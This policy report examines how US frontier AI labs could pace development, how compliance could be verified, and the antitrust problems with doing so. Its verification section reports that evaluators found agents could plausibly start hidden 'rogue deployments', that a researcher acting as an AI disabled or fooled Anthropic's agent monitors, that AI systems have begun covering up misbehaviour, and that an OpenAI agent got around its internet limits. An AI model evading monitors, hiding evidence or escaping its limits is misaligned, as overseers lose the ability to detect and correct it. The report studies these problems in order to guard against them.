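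### Should a slowdown start early or late?

The AI Futures Project is confident that strict pacing should begin around the time a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than give up AI. Its staff's median forecasts for that moment range from 2027 to 2030. The staff disagree about whether strict pacing would be useful today, but all favour a moderate trial, such as requiring labs to spend 5 to 20 percent of their compute on published safety research.

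The case for waiting to slow development is that extra time would be more useful later, when more capable models could help researchers solve safety problems and the dangers would be clearer. A slowdown now would mostly postpone those models and add less time to the dangerous period that follows. It might also use up part of the American lead over China, although that depends on how much Chinese labs learn or steal from American ones.

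Waiting is also risky. Officials might not recognise the right moment until it had passed, a new government might abandon the plan, and an agency that had never enforced a limit would have to learn how during an emergency. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's post estimated that Congress and an agency would need four to six years to produce an enforceable rule. Another replied that Congress can pass a law within days in a crisis. Both could be right, because hiring inspectors and working out definitions usually takes much longer than a vote.

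In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock propose avoiding heavy regulation for now while building the government's ability to regulate later. They recommend reporting requirements, whistleblower protections, testing capacity and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. The costs would fall mainly on taxpayers, so the government would lose little if the danger turned out to be small. But reports and tests would not show whether a compute limit works in practice. A small trial of published safety research would provide some of that practical experience while reducing anyone's lead only slightly.

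Others think it is too late for trials. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, whom thezvi quotes, argues that the danger is now so great that nobody at a frontier lab should be doing capability research. He says the labs are not in a prisoner's dilemma, because each lab that stops makes it easier for the others to follow. thezvi did not yet agree, but said that the summer's events had made him much less sure. Irving's argument is persuasive only if the danger already outweighs the loss of a lab's position, and a lab that doubted this would have good reason to let its rivals stop first.

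### What would people lose by waiting?

IFP warns against treating a slowdown lightly because more advanced AI might speed up economic growth or help scientists find new cures. If a better model would have led to a treatment in 2029 and a slowdown delayed that model by a year, some patients would die before the treatment arrived.

Rodriguez points out that even if labs stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, people could keep using today's models, which science and business have barely begun to exploit. A compute rule might even make existing models cheaper and easier to use. If labs had to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers, the illustrative lab that now uses 19 percent would have to offer customers more than three times as much, if they wanted it.

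Dean Ball of OpenAI says that he and most of the signatories he knows have in mind a temporary limit on a future acceleration, with progress still much faster than today's. Even so, such a limit would not help a patient whose cure depended on the next generation of models. The compute shares in the AI Futures Project's example would also cut research immediately if the government imposed them today.

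Whether the delay is worthwhile depends mostly on the size of the risk. In the group's illustration, pacing reduces the chance of losing control of the future from 75 to 40 percent, and a year's delay is small by comparison. Someone who thinks the risk is 1 percent, and that pacing would barely change it, could reasonably prefer to have the cures earlier. IFP adds that refusing to prepare may not protect those benefits either. After a serious accident, a frightened public could demand a much cruder measure, such as a ban on new data centres, which would also restrict the use of models that were already safe.

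## How could anyone check that developers comply?

Every rule for slowing AI development depends on facts that only the developer can easily see. If the law capped research at 5 percent of a lab's compute, officials would have to find out how much compute the lab had and how it was used. An age limit or a risk ceiling would also require them to know what the lab's internal models could do. And they would want good evidence that the lab wasn't hiding anything significant, because accurate records of one data centre would be of little use if the lab had a second one it hadn't disclosed.

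Verification means checking these things without relying on the developer's word. No method covers all of them, so a working scheme would have to combine several.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness in late 2026 | Cost and exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside labs | Internal capabilities, use of compute | In use at Anthropic | Scarce specialists, who see trade secrets |
| Whistleblowers | Hidden projects, false records | Partial legal protection | Cheap, but secrets reach officials |
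| Compute records | Total use and any unexplained remainder | Possible within a year, on a 2025 estimate | Staff and repeated work; shows the size of jobs |
| Secure-hardware attestations | Which program a chip ran | Hardware on sale, mainly for data security | Moderate cost, little exposure |
| Cryptographic proofs | That a stated computation is genuine | Small demonstrations | Very heavy computing, almost no exposure |
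| Network taps | Whether traffic matches declared work | Designs | New equipment; could expose users' data |
| Chip location checks | Where a chip is | Bill close to passage | Low cost; shows only location |
| Inference-only hardware | That chips cannot easily train large models | Proposal | Refitting and lost flexibility, little exposure |

### Evaluators inside the labs

In May 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, such as how they used those models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its staff used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. The companies also told METR privately about incidents in which their agents had misbehaved.

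METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company had seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

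The method matters more for pacing than these findings do. Outside testers usually study one model around the time of its release. METR studied the models each company was using internally, and it could repeat this every few months whether or not a release was planned. Executive Order 14409 gives the government no such access. But METR was assessing danger and had no development limit to check the companies against.

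Evaluators also need records they can trust. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. METR's *Updates* reports that in October, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring system over a similar length of time. METR warned the same month that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. An auditor who relies on a lab's logs therefore has to consider whether the lab's own models could have altered them.

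### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's next project came closer to what a pacing rule would require, because it tried to measure how much AI was speeding up AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study ran from 12 August to 29 October and occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees, for a total of roughly half a year of one person's time. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. A permanent team of this size at each of five labs would need only 12 or 13 people in total.

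METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices of method gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

This spread would make a precise speed limit hard to enforce in court. If a law forbade labs to go faster than 1.5 times the historical rate, METR's central estimate would put Anthropic well over the limit, but the company could cite a defensible analysis that put it under. Evaluators can still detect a large change in speed. The share of chips that a lab uses for research is easier to measure than its speed.

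METR did learn things that outsiders could not have known. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of the models METR studied were unreleased and had finished training between July and October. Staff with access to the most capable one said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Productivity and progress are different things, but the gap between 12 and 2 suggests that officials should not judge the pace of research by asking employees for their impressions. METR (2026) had similarly argued in May that a staff survey cited in an Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was too small.

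#### Evidence the public cannot see

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's published study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR disclosed in the study that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

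Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that withholding details made METR's work harder to check. He defended the decision, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His argument is self-interested but correct, since an evaluator who published everything could speed up the research that a pacing rule is meant to slow. A government agency could read the full version in confidence, which would help officials enforce a rule, but rival labs and the public would still have to trust those officials.

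The terms for METR's continuing work are better. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and internal tools, and can publish without prior approval. Anthropic may ask them to remove only certain material, including customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. Most other evaluators get less access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access and reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit at the lowest level, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

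#### Can six people audit a lab?

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks independent researchers can't check that developers comply. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of process. Six people reading everything a lab produces would spend most of their time keeping up. He is right if their job is to find any serious problem anywhere in the company, but checking a compute cap would be a much narrower task.

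Money can compromise evaluators too. METR took no payment for the acceleration study, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. It can afford to work unpaid because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. Anthropic does pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that evaluators should have no other significant business with the lab they evaluate, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A government scheme could avoid the problem by collecting a fee from every lab and choosing the evaluators itself.

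An organisation that works inside several labs accumulates secrets from all of them, which makes it a target for spies. METR (2026) sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality and restricts who may see each. It had two security incidents this year. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

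Independent review has at least produced public disagreement. Anthropic judged in August that the risk of catastrophe from its automated research was low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was low for the models of mid-July but thought they had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. Nobody had to act on METR's finding, but under a binding rule, such a finding could start an investigation.

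### What employees could report

The AI Futures Project thinks interviews with employees and protection for whistleblowers might be enough to check how a US lab divides its compute, if the government also imposed harsh penalties. Inspectors would speak privately to the engineers who schedule jobs on the chips, compare their accounts with the company's records and follow up any contradictions. An employee who knew of a hidden project could report it without waiting for an interview.

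Whistleblowing needs no new technology and costs little, but it does need legal protection. Employees have to know that they can give officials trade secrets without losing their jobs or being sued. California already protects staff at frontier developers who report catastrophic dangers or breaches of its AI law. An engineer who reported that a lab was using 8 percent of its compute for research instead of the permitted 5 might not be protected unless a pacing law covered such reports.

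A large secret project currently needs many people, any of whom might reveal it. Automated research could weaken this safeguard, because a few senior people could direct a forbidden project if AI agents wrote the code and ran the experiments.

### Accounting for compute

Inspectors can compare records with what employees say. In compute accounting, the operator of a data centre declares what computation its chips did, and inspectors verify as much of it as they can. They then subtract the verified amount from the most the chips could have done. If little is left over, the chips cannot also have carried out a large forbidden training run.

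Take a lab with 100,000 chips, each of which performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice. Thirty days contain about 2.6 million seconds, so the lab can perform:

100,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 2.6 × 10^6 ≈ 10^26 FLOP

Suppose a lab used at most 10^26 FLOP in a month. If it can prove that 95 percent of this went on permitted work, it had at most 5 × 10^24 FLOP left for capability research. To test the lab's declarations about how it used its compute, inspectors would rerun small parts of randomly chosen jobs and check whether the results matched.

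*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of this method as medium and estimates the time needed at under a year. One difficulty is that chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so a lab might honestly declare a training run of 10^25 FLOP when its chips had performed 1.5 × 10^25. The difference of 5 × 10^24 FLOP equals the whole research allowance in the example above. Inspectors would therefore need to understand the training code to tell an innocent discrepancy from a violation.

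The main costs of checking are staff and the compute to rerun samples of a lab's work. Even a basic record reveals the size and timing of a lab's training runs, which rivals would want to know. Rerunning a job exposes more, because inspectors need the code and the data. If the job served customers, the data may include their private requests. Running the checks on isolated machines inside the lab would reduce the risk of leaks.

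### Attestations and cryptographic proofs

Labs might have to reveal less if their hardware could confirm what it had run. Some processors contain a trusted execution environment, a protected area that keeps programs and data secret from the machine's operator. The manufacturer gives each processor a secret key. When a program starts, the processor calculates a short fingerprint of the code and signs it with the key. The signed result is called an attestation, and an inspector can check that the signature is genuine and that the fingerprint belongs to an approved program.

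Nvidia has included such features in its data-centre chips since the H100 generation, mainly so that cloud customers can protect their data. Enforcing a limit on AI development would be a newer use. The inspector would learn which program ran without seeing the model's weights or users' conversations. But an approved program for answering requests could serve a paying customer or one of the lab's own AI researchers, so the attestation would also have to cover where the requests came from. The method also relies on the manufacturer, and on nobody tampering with the chip.

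A lab can use a zero-knowledge proof to show mathematically which model it ran. It first publishes a commitment to the model, a short code that it could not practically have produced from different weights. Whenever it runs the model, it can compute a proof that those weights produced a particular answer to a particular request. An inspector can check the proof quickly without learning anything about the weights.

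The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to generate the proof. In 2024, a system called zkLLM could prove a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by frontier standards, in under 15 minutes. The run itself takes a fraction of a second on a modern chip. A lab could not feasibly generate a proof for every request, though it might do so for a random sample. A valid proof also doesn't show whether the lab ran other, undisclosed computations.

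### Monitoring data-centre traffic

Network taps could help find those other computations. A tap is a device that copies data passing through a connection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how inspectors could use them:

1. They install taps on the connections of every AI chip or every server, with seals that show any tampering.
2. The taps record random samples of the data going in and out.
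3. The developer declares which programs the data centre ran.
4. The inspectors check whether those programs account for the samples.

Taps might also help show that a data centre has no room for an undeclared model. Inspectors would send the data centre enough random data to fill most of its memory and then confirm that the data was still there.

A tap that copies the traffic between a chip and its memory, or between neighbouring chips, would reveal the most but would be very difficult to install. Servers and network switches are easier to reach, but taps there would miss much of the work because it happens inside the machines.

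These verification methods are still designs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" that would capture a data centre's traffic in a way that both sides of an agreement could trust. The proposal is a schematic and doesn't settle how much such devices would cost across a large data centre or how much they would slow it down. The traffic samples could also contain customers' private messages. The AI Futures Project thinks technical measures may reduce this problem, but a lab would need to know which ones before it let anyone copy its traffic.

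### Hardware that only runs finished models

Officials would have less to monitor if some chips could not train large models. Training usually involves thousands of chips constantly exchanging updates, but a much smaller group can answer a customer's request by itself. Engineers could therefore restrict the connections between groups so that the chips still served customers almost as well but trained large models very slowly.

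The AI Futures Project favours refitting existing data centres in this way, especially for an international agreement, and wants the work to begin before an agreement so that the change would be faster and cheaper. The hardware reveals almost nothing about a lab's secrets, but a company would lose flexibility because it could no longer switch its chips to training when customers were asleep.

Restricting chips to inference would not stop automated research, because AI systems that do research run on inference. Some kinds of training also use much of their compute to have a model attempt tasks and to grade the results, and the restricted chips could do that part. Inspectors would still have to check who was using the model.

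### Chip location and the law

Congress has focused mostly on finding out where chips are. A server in a known place can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away, since the signal had to travel in both directions. A slow connection can make the chip seem further away but never closer. Several servers can narrow down its position, provided nobody has extracted the key from the chip.

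The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would use location checks to combat the smuggling of advanced chips to China. As drafted, it would allow these checks to rely on inspections, company statements or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that they could track the chips. They never put this in writing and Nvidia did not confirm it, so the evidence is one legislator's recollection, but it suggests that the industry's objection concerns cost or sales more than engineering.

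By November, the Senate had included the bill in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval supporters needed to include it in the final package, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still had to pass that package, as it has done every year for half a century.

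The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee approved in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips, so a law passed this month might have no effect on chips until December 2027. Rehman (2026), a blogger without legal training, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the chips beforehand, so visits should be random or at very short notice. The bill doesn't forbid such visits, and the department could require them.

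The bill's scope is a larger limitation for pacing, because it concerns chips sent abroad and the leading US labs do much of their work at home. Tracking a chip's location also doesn't show how it is used. Officials might learn that a chip was in an approved data centre in Malaysia, but not whether it was serving customers or training a model. The Commerce Department has begun to ask about use in one respect. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* reports a rule of 19 November that requires licences for some overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Operators will have to know who their large customers are, and any wider system of compute records would need the same information.

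### Why a rival state is harder to check

Government investigators can demand an American company's documents, question its staff under oath and obtain a warrant to search its buildings. US courts also have jurisdiction over its chip supplier, electricity company and cloud provider. A manager who falsified records would risk prison, and many of the employees needed to help could leave for a competitor instead.

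The AI Futures Project thinks that auditors inside the labs, backed by government enforcement, should be enough to check compliance with a domestic rule. Software attestations and proofs could add assurance. A company could probably defeat them only by physically tampering with machines in its own data centre, which the group considers unlikely.

A government that wanted to cheat would have far more options. It could interfere with chips before they reached the data centre, order its intelligence service to help with the deception and punish anyone who spoke to inspectors. It would also suspect foreign inspectors of spying, sometimes with good reason. The two sides would have to agree on the auditors and their equipment, and each might demand much deeper access than a domestic regulator would need. The AI Futures Project warns that if the United States and China wanted to slow down quickly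 without having prepared these verification methods, each might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a time because neither could prove what its chips were doing.

### Dark compute

Every technical method described so far works only on hardware that inspectors know about. The rest is called "dark compute", and it includes smuggled chips, chips that a company bought before a register existed, and data centres in countries outside an agreement. The Secure Gateway Device proposal explicitly leaves dark compute out of scope.

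A strict limit on research compute makes even a small stock of hidden chips valuable. If a lab has 100,000 registered chips and may use 5,000 for capability research, another 5,000 hidden chips would double its research compute. They would be less than 5 percent of all its chips, so a register that was 95 percent complete could omit all of them.

Hiding 5,000 chips in the United States would still be difficult. The chips and their cooling would use several megawatts of electricity, as much as several thousand homes, and the supplier would have a record of the sale. Investigators could compare sales, power use and satellite images with the register, and staff could report the site. A small cluster inside an ordinary commercial data centre would be harder to spot, as would computing capacity that a lab rented abroad through another company.

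Smaller amounts of hidden hardware may also come to matter. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) notes that frontier projects are probably easy to see now because training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change. If better algorithms let a developer achieve the same result with a tenth of the hardware, inspectors would have to find clusters a tenth of the size. A register is therefore most useful if the government starts it early, before more chips go untracked. It can give the government more time, but it can't guarantee a limit on capabilities indefinitely.

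### What the US government funds, tests and requires

Federal support is strongest for testing models and locating chips. CAISI and the NSA measure what models can do, and METR lists at least one unnamed government unit among the users of Hawk, its free software for running large numbers of evaluations. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring location checks for advanced chips, and the Chip Security Act would require some form of checking for exports.

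Much less is in place to check how a lab uses its compute. The auditors that companies hire under the Accord don't have to examine compute. Neither the Accord nor the section of Executive Order 14409 on frontier models funds attestations, cryptographic proofs or network taps. The AI Futures Project has urged the government or the companies to fund such tools.

It also suggests that the government test verification methods before imposing any limits. One lab could let auditors measure, for three months, what share of its compute served outside customers. The auditors would record how long the work took, how often the lab's figures were wrong and what confidential information they had to see. The lab would have little reason to cheat because nothing would depend on the result, so this trial alone would not show whether the method could catch a determined violator. To test that, a second team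 could try to deceive the auditors, much as METR's researcher did with Anthropic's monitors. CAISI would be a natural organiser, but it would need more money or outside help.

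## How could competing American labs be brought into one arrangement?

A lab that opens its records to inspectors gains little if its rivals keep racing in private. This is the prisoner's dilemma again. Suppose two labs each decide whether to pace their development or race, and each gives the result an illustrative score from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| | Lab B paces | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A paces** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
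| **Lab A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Lab A gets one more point by racing than by pacing, whatever Lab B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B paces, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 points each, although each would get 3 if both paced.

Suppose the government imposes a penalty, p, on any lab that races. Racing is then worth 4 − p if the other lab paces and 2 − p if the other lab races too. Pacing is better in both cases if p is greater than 1. With a penalty of 1.5, racing is worth 2.5 against 3 for pacing if the other lab paces, and 0.5 against 1 if it races. Both labs therefore pace and get 3, and neither incurs the penalty.

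This result fails if a third lab escapes the penalty. Assume that a lab gets 1 whenever it paces while any rival races. Lab C faces no penalty, so it races and gets 4. A and B still pace, because the penalty makes racing even worse for them, but they now get only 1 each. Without the rule, all three would have raced and gotten 2 each. The rule therefore leaves A and B worse off, and the most capable model still arrives on C's schedule. A and B would have good reason to lobby against the rule, or to leave if membership were voluntary.

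A penalty would have to be very large to deter a lab from racing. The AI Kill Switch Act's maximum fine would come to $1.8 billion over 90 days, about 2 percent of the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised when it went public on 19 November, according to UA.News. A lab that valued a three-month lead at more than $1.8 billion could pay the fine and race.

The table omits several features of the real contest. Labs choose again every few months, so they can respond to a rival's racing by racing too, but only if they can see what the rival is doing. They can also slow down a little instead of choosing between two extremes. Some labs start ahead of others, and a leader could survive a delay that would ruin a company in fifth place. The table also leaves out the public, which would suffer from an accident without having had a choice. And a lab that thought racing would probably end in disaster would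 score it far below 2, and might stop even if its rivals didn't.

Reputation can also give labs a reason to pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This would make pacing alone more attractive to a lab. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* cautions that candidates may praise the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false idea of how much it matters. Amodei doesn't think reputation is enough, since he wants Congress to make the rules binding.

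### What the lab leaders want

Amodei set out his plan on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had advanced much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face breach had shown how a swarm of misaligned agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the whole internet. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he didn't explain how he reached this forecast.

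His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Every frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access like that of its employees.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

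Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* reports that Altman replied the same day that OpenAI would do the same, and that Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed the essay. But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, and Musk named no policy. The step Altman matched is the least demanding one, since evaluators can see that a lab is racing but can't make it slow down.

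OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules three days before Amodei's essay, according to Reuters. Zuckerberg, by contrast, implied in mid-September that the industry had no need to slow down together, and cited Meta's decision to delay one of its own Muse models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. That delay shows that a company can hold back a product it considers unsafe, but not that it would hold back a safe product whose successor might be dangerous.

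By 30 November the leaders agreed more about the need for government than about what it should do, and it was unclear which limit they would accept. Amodei wanted Congress to require risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a waiting period before a new model could help build the next one, and safety thresholds that labs must meet before advancing further. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how much smarter than humans AI may become. Hassabis backed a British call for a global pact to keep AI under human control. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said there was "no path forward without regulation".

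None of these proposals would stop AI development. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the most powerful AI first. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

### What labs do on their own

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will use as its models become more capable, used to include an unconditional pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic removed that pledge in February 2026. Under the new version, Semafor reported, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, so it no longer promises to accept a score of 1 in the table.

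Labs have still paused when their own systems went wrong. After the July breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, and slowed other development, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. OpenAI said in August that this pause had lasted two weeks and applied to training meant for deployment. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning exercises for several weeks. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got around the limits on its internet access. Within days OpenAI said it would pause all other training of its most capable models that involved tool use until it was confident in additional safeguards.

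These pauses are good evidence that labs can pause work despite competition. But OpenAI had just seen its agents attack another company, and continuing could have led to another breach. The pauses covered particular kinds of work, and the companies decided when to end them. We can infer little from them about whether a lab would wait for months over a danger that had not yet appeared.

Anthropic's decision to delay its next flagship model is better evidence, because Amodei says no incident prompted it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the company has also held back general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to security, safety and compliance, and that more than 100 other employees are following them. Amodei called the six-week delay "very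 substantial" because leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Even so, the delay fits the February policy, which allows for a pause when Anthropic is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, considered Anthropic the leader of the race in September.

Anthropic also waits 14 days before letting a newly trained model that advances the frontier help with research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants the law to require a minimum wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. That minimum is about four to six times as long as Anthropic's own wait, a gap that roughly indicates how much competition still limits what a willing lab will do alone.

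### What has followed since October

The September endorsements didn't obviously slow product launches. Anthropic launched its small model Haiku 5.5 on 7 October, the day OpenAI began rolling out a new GPT-6 interface, and Google announced a workplace agent the next day, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. A cheaper model or a new interface needn't advance the frontier, so these launches don't prove anyone broke a promise. Google's record is more relevant. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, shortly before Anthropic announced its delay.

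Both labs that promised to admit evaluators have begun to do so, but thezvi thinks the access falls short of what they promised. He suggests that openness is expensive and annoying even for a well-meaning lab, because it has intellectual property to protect.

Congress had passed no new AI law by early December. Amodei's latest proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). The politics may change in January, when Democrats take control of both the House and the Senate. Their leaders have called for a bill to address public anxiety about AI. The White House may resist it, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). If Trump vetoed a bill, Democrats would need many Republican votes to override him.

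### Why a private agreement could be illegal

If the labs agreed among themselves to slow down, they might break the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those between competitors simply to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal "per se", without examining their effects. For most others, courts apply the "rule of reason" and weigh the benefits to competition against the harm.

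The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a pacing agreement could count as a restriction on output. How a court classified the agreement would then probably decide the case, because a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement that is illegal per se. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety justification even without applying the per se label. A society of engineers had defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court said Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

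Different kinds of cooperation carry very different risks. The ranking below combines analyses from Holland & Knight and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. It is only a rough guide, because risk also depends on the details of each arrangement.

| What labs might do together | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Share technical details of attacks, vulnerabilities and incidents | Low |
| Fund safety research together while each sets its own schedule | Fairly low |
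| Adopt common technical standards | Moderate, and higher if the standards exclude rivals |
| Exchange release dates or plans for training | High |
| Agree to cap research compute or delay new models | Highest |

Pacing depends most on the last two rows. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives joint research some protection, including a guarantee that courts will judge it under the rule of reason, but a promise to do less research is hard to present as joint research.

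Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed the first lawsuit within about a week of Amodei's September essay. The proposed class action accuses OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow AI development, according to Slashdot's *Lawsuit Says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI And Google Made Illegal Agreement* (2026). AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports the claim that this could harm paying customers. The plaintiffs must show that the companies made an agreement, and public expressions of support may not be enough. The launches that followed also make it harder to argue that customers received less. Still, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage the conversations that coordination would require.

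#### What the government could change

Amodei asked for "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions" in a footnote to his essay. Mediation alone would give the labs limited protection from antitrust law. In 1940 oil companies accused of propping up prices argued that federal officials had known of and approved their scheme. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had not authorised the scheme. The labs would face the same problem if an official from the Super Intelligence Force chaired a meeting about training schedules.

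Labs could get more certainty from a clearance letter, in which the Justice Department reviews a planned arrangement in advance and states whether it intends to challenge it. The department is also reportedly considering new guidance on AI safety, and Stanley Woodward, who heads its Antitrust Division, has offered to meet any frontier lab with a concern. He pointed to a 2014 policy statement that helped companies share information about cyber threats, but that statement covered technical details such as attack signatures, not output or release dates. Neither guidance nor a letter would stop private plaintiffs from suing, although judges might find the government's view persuasive.

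Congress could go further and pass an antitrust exemption that also blocks private suits. Antitrust officials from both parties are sceptical. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". His opinion matters especially because he helps lead the Force, the most obvious government body to convene the labs. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division under Biden, argues that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and think labs can hold safety talks without one.

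Kanter is right about the first rows of the table, but his argument doesn't help labs that want to agree on how fast to develop AI. The Defense Production Act might help them. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power during the Covid-19 pandemic to coordinate the supply of medical equipment. Using it to slow AI development would be a stretch, because the act is meant to increase supply.

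The simplest option is for the government to set the limit itself. A lab that obeys a law has not made an agreement with its rivals, so it needs no antitrust exemption. A law also covers labs that would not join voluntarily, which is why Amodei considers regulation the most effective form of pacing. Because laws take time, he thinks companies should work together on voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

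### Ways to secure participation

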